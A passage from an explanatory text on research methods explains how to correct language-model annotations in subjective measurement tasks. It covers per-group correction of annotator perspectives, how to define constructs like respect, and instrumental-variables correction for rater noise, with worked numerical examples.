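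The size of the shift also depended on whether the annotators were rating officers or drivers, so it could distort comparisons between the two. If the estimates are accurate, the former law enforcement workers would raise drivers' scores relative to officers' by about 0.3 points, and the annotators who had been arrested would lower them by about 0.4. Studies that corrected a model's scores with labels from different groups could therefore disagree about whether officers or drivers were more respectful.

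One response is to correct the estimate separately for each group of annotators. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* does this for ratings of politeness and offensiveness. When GPT-5.2 rated offensiveness without examples, its confidence intervals contained the average human rating for an age group 12% of the time before correction and 95% after.

The paper's method also collects more labels from groups whose ratings the model predicts badly. This made the estimates for people over 50 more accurate but the average across age groups slightly less accurate. Separate estimates for each group show how much the answer depends on the annotators, but whose view to use depends on the research question. A study of whether drivers feel respected should use ratings from people like those drivers, while a study of whether officers follow their training might use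 ratings from police instructors.

Sometimes a researcher can't describe what a correct label for a concept like respect would be. The researcher could define respect as whatever a particular model returns for a particular prompt, which would make the scores correct by definition. Ludwig and colleagues object that every new model would change the concept, and that readers care about respect, not a model's output. They recommend comparing the model's labels with experts' labels and using the disagreements to work out what the concept means.

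### Using a second rater to correct for noise

Even unprejudiced coders make random mistakes, which shrink the estimated effect when a researcher uses warmth scores to explain an outcome such as how much a teacher's pupils learn. If the true slope is 0.50 and 60% of the variation in a coder's ratings reflects real differences in warmth, the estimated slope will be 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30.

*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* points out that standard corrections would then pull the model's estimate towards 0.30, and that collecting more labels of the same quality wouldn't help. The paper shows that this problem occurs in practice, using 10,489 television advertisements and 14,164 human annotations. Uncorrected model labels sometimes gave estimates closer to the best available approximation of the truth than human labels did, especially for features people often disagreed on.

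In an earlier version of the work, *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance*, Overgoor, Knight and Bart (2025) stressed the opposite danger. They found that errors in off-the-shelf models' labels could make an effect significant in the wrong direction. Training a model on their human labels largely fixed this and also revealed effects that were not detected with the noisier human labels. But a model trained this way can still learn any prejudice the coders share.

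The later paper's remedy for noise is to have a second person rate the same items independently. In the textbook version of this method, known as instrumental variables, the slope is

slope = covariance(outcome, rater 2) / covariance(rater 1, rater 2)

The raters' random mistakes are unrelated, so the covariance between their scores contains only the real variation in warmth. Suppose the true slope is 0.50 and each rater's scores have a variance of 1.0, of which 0.6 is real. The covariance between the outcome and either rater's scores is then 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30. Dividing this by rater 1's full variance gives a slope of 0.30, which is too small, but dividing it by the covariance between the raters gives 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.50. This formula is for numerical scores. With yes-or-no labels, it overstates the effect because a rater can only make a mistake in one direction on each item.

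The method works badly when raters barely agree, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in it change the slope a lot. It also assumes that the raters' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the outcome. Two coders who both hear a dialect as cold would make related mistakes. If this shared prejudice accounted for 0.2 of each rater's variance and were unrelated to the outcome, the estimated slope would be 0.30 / 0.8, or about 0.38. If the pupils of teachers who speak the dialect also had different test results for other reasons, the estimate could be too high or too low.
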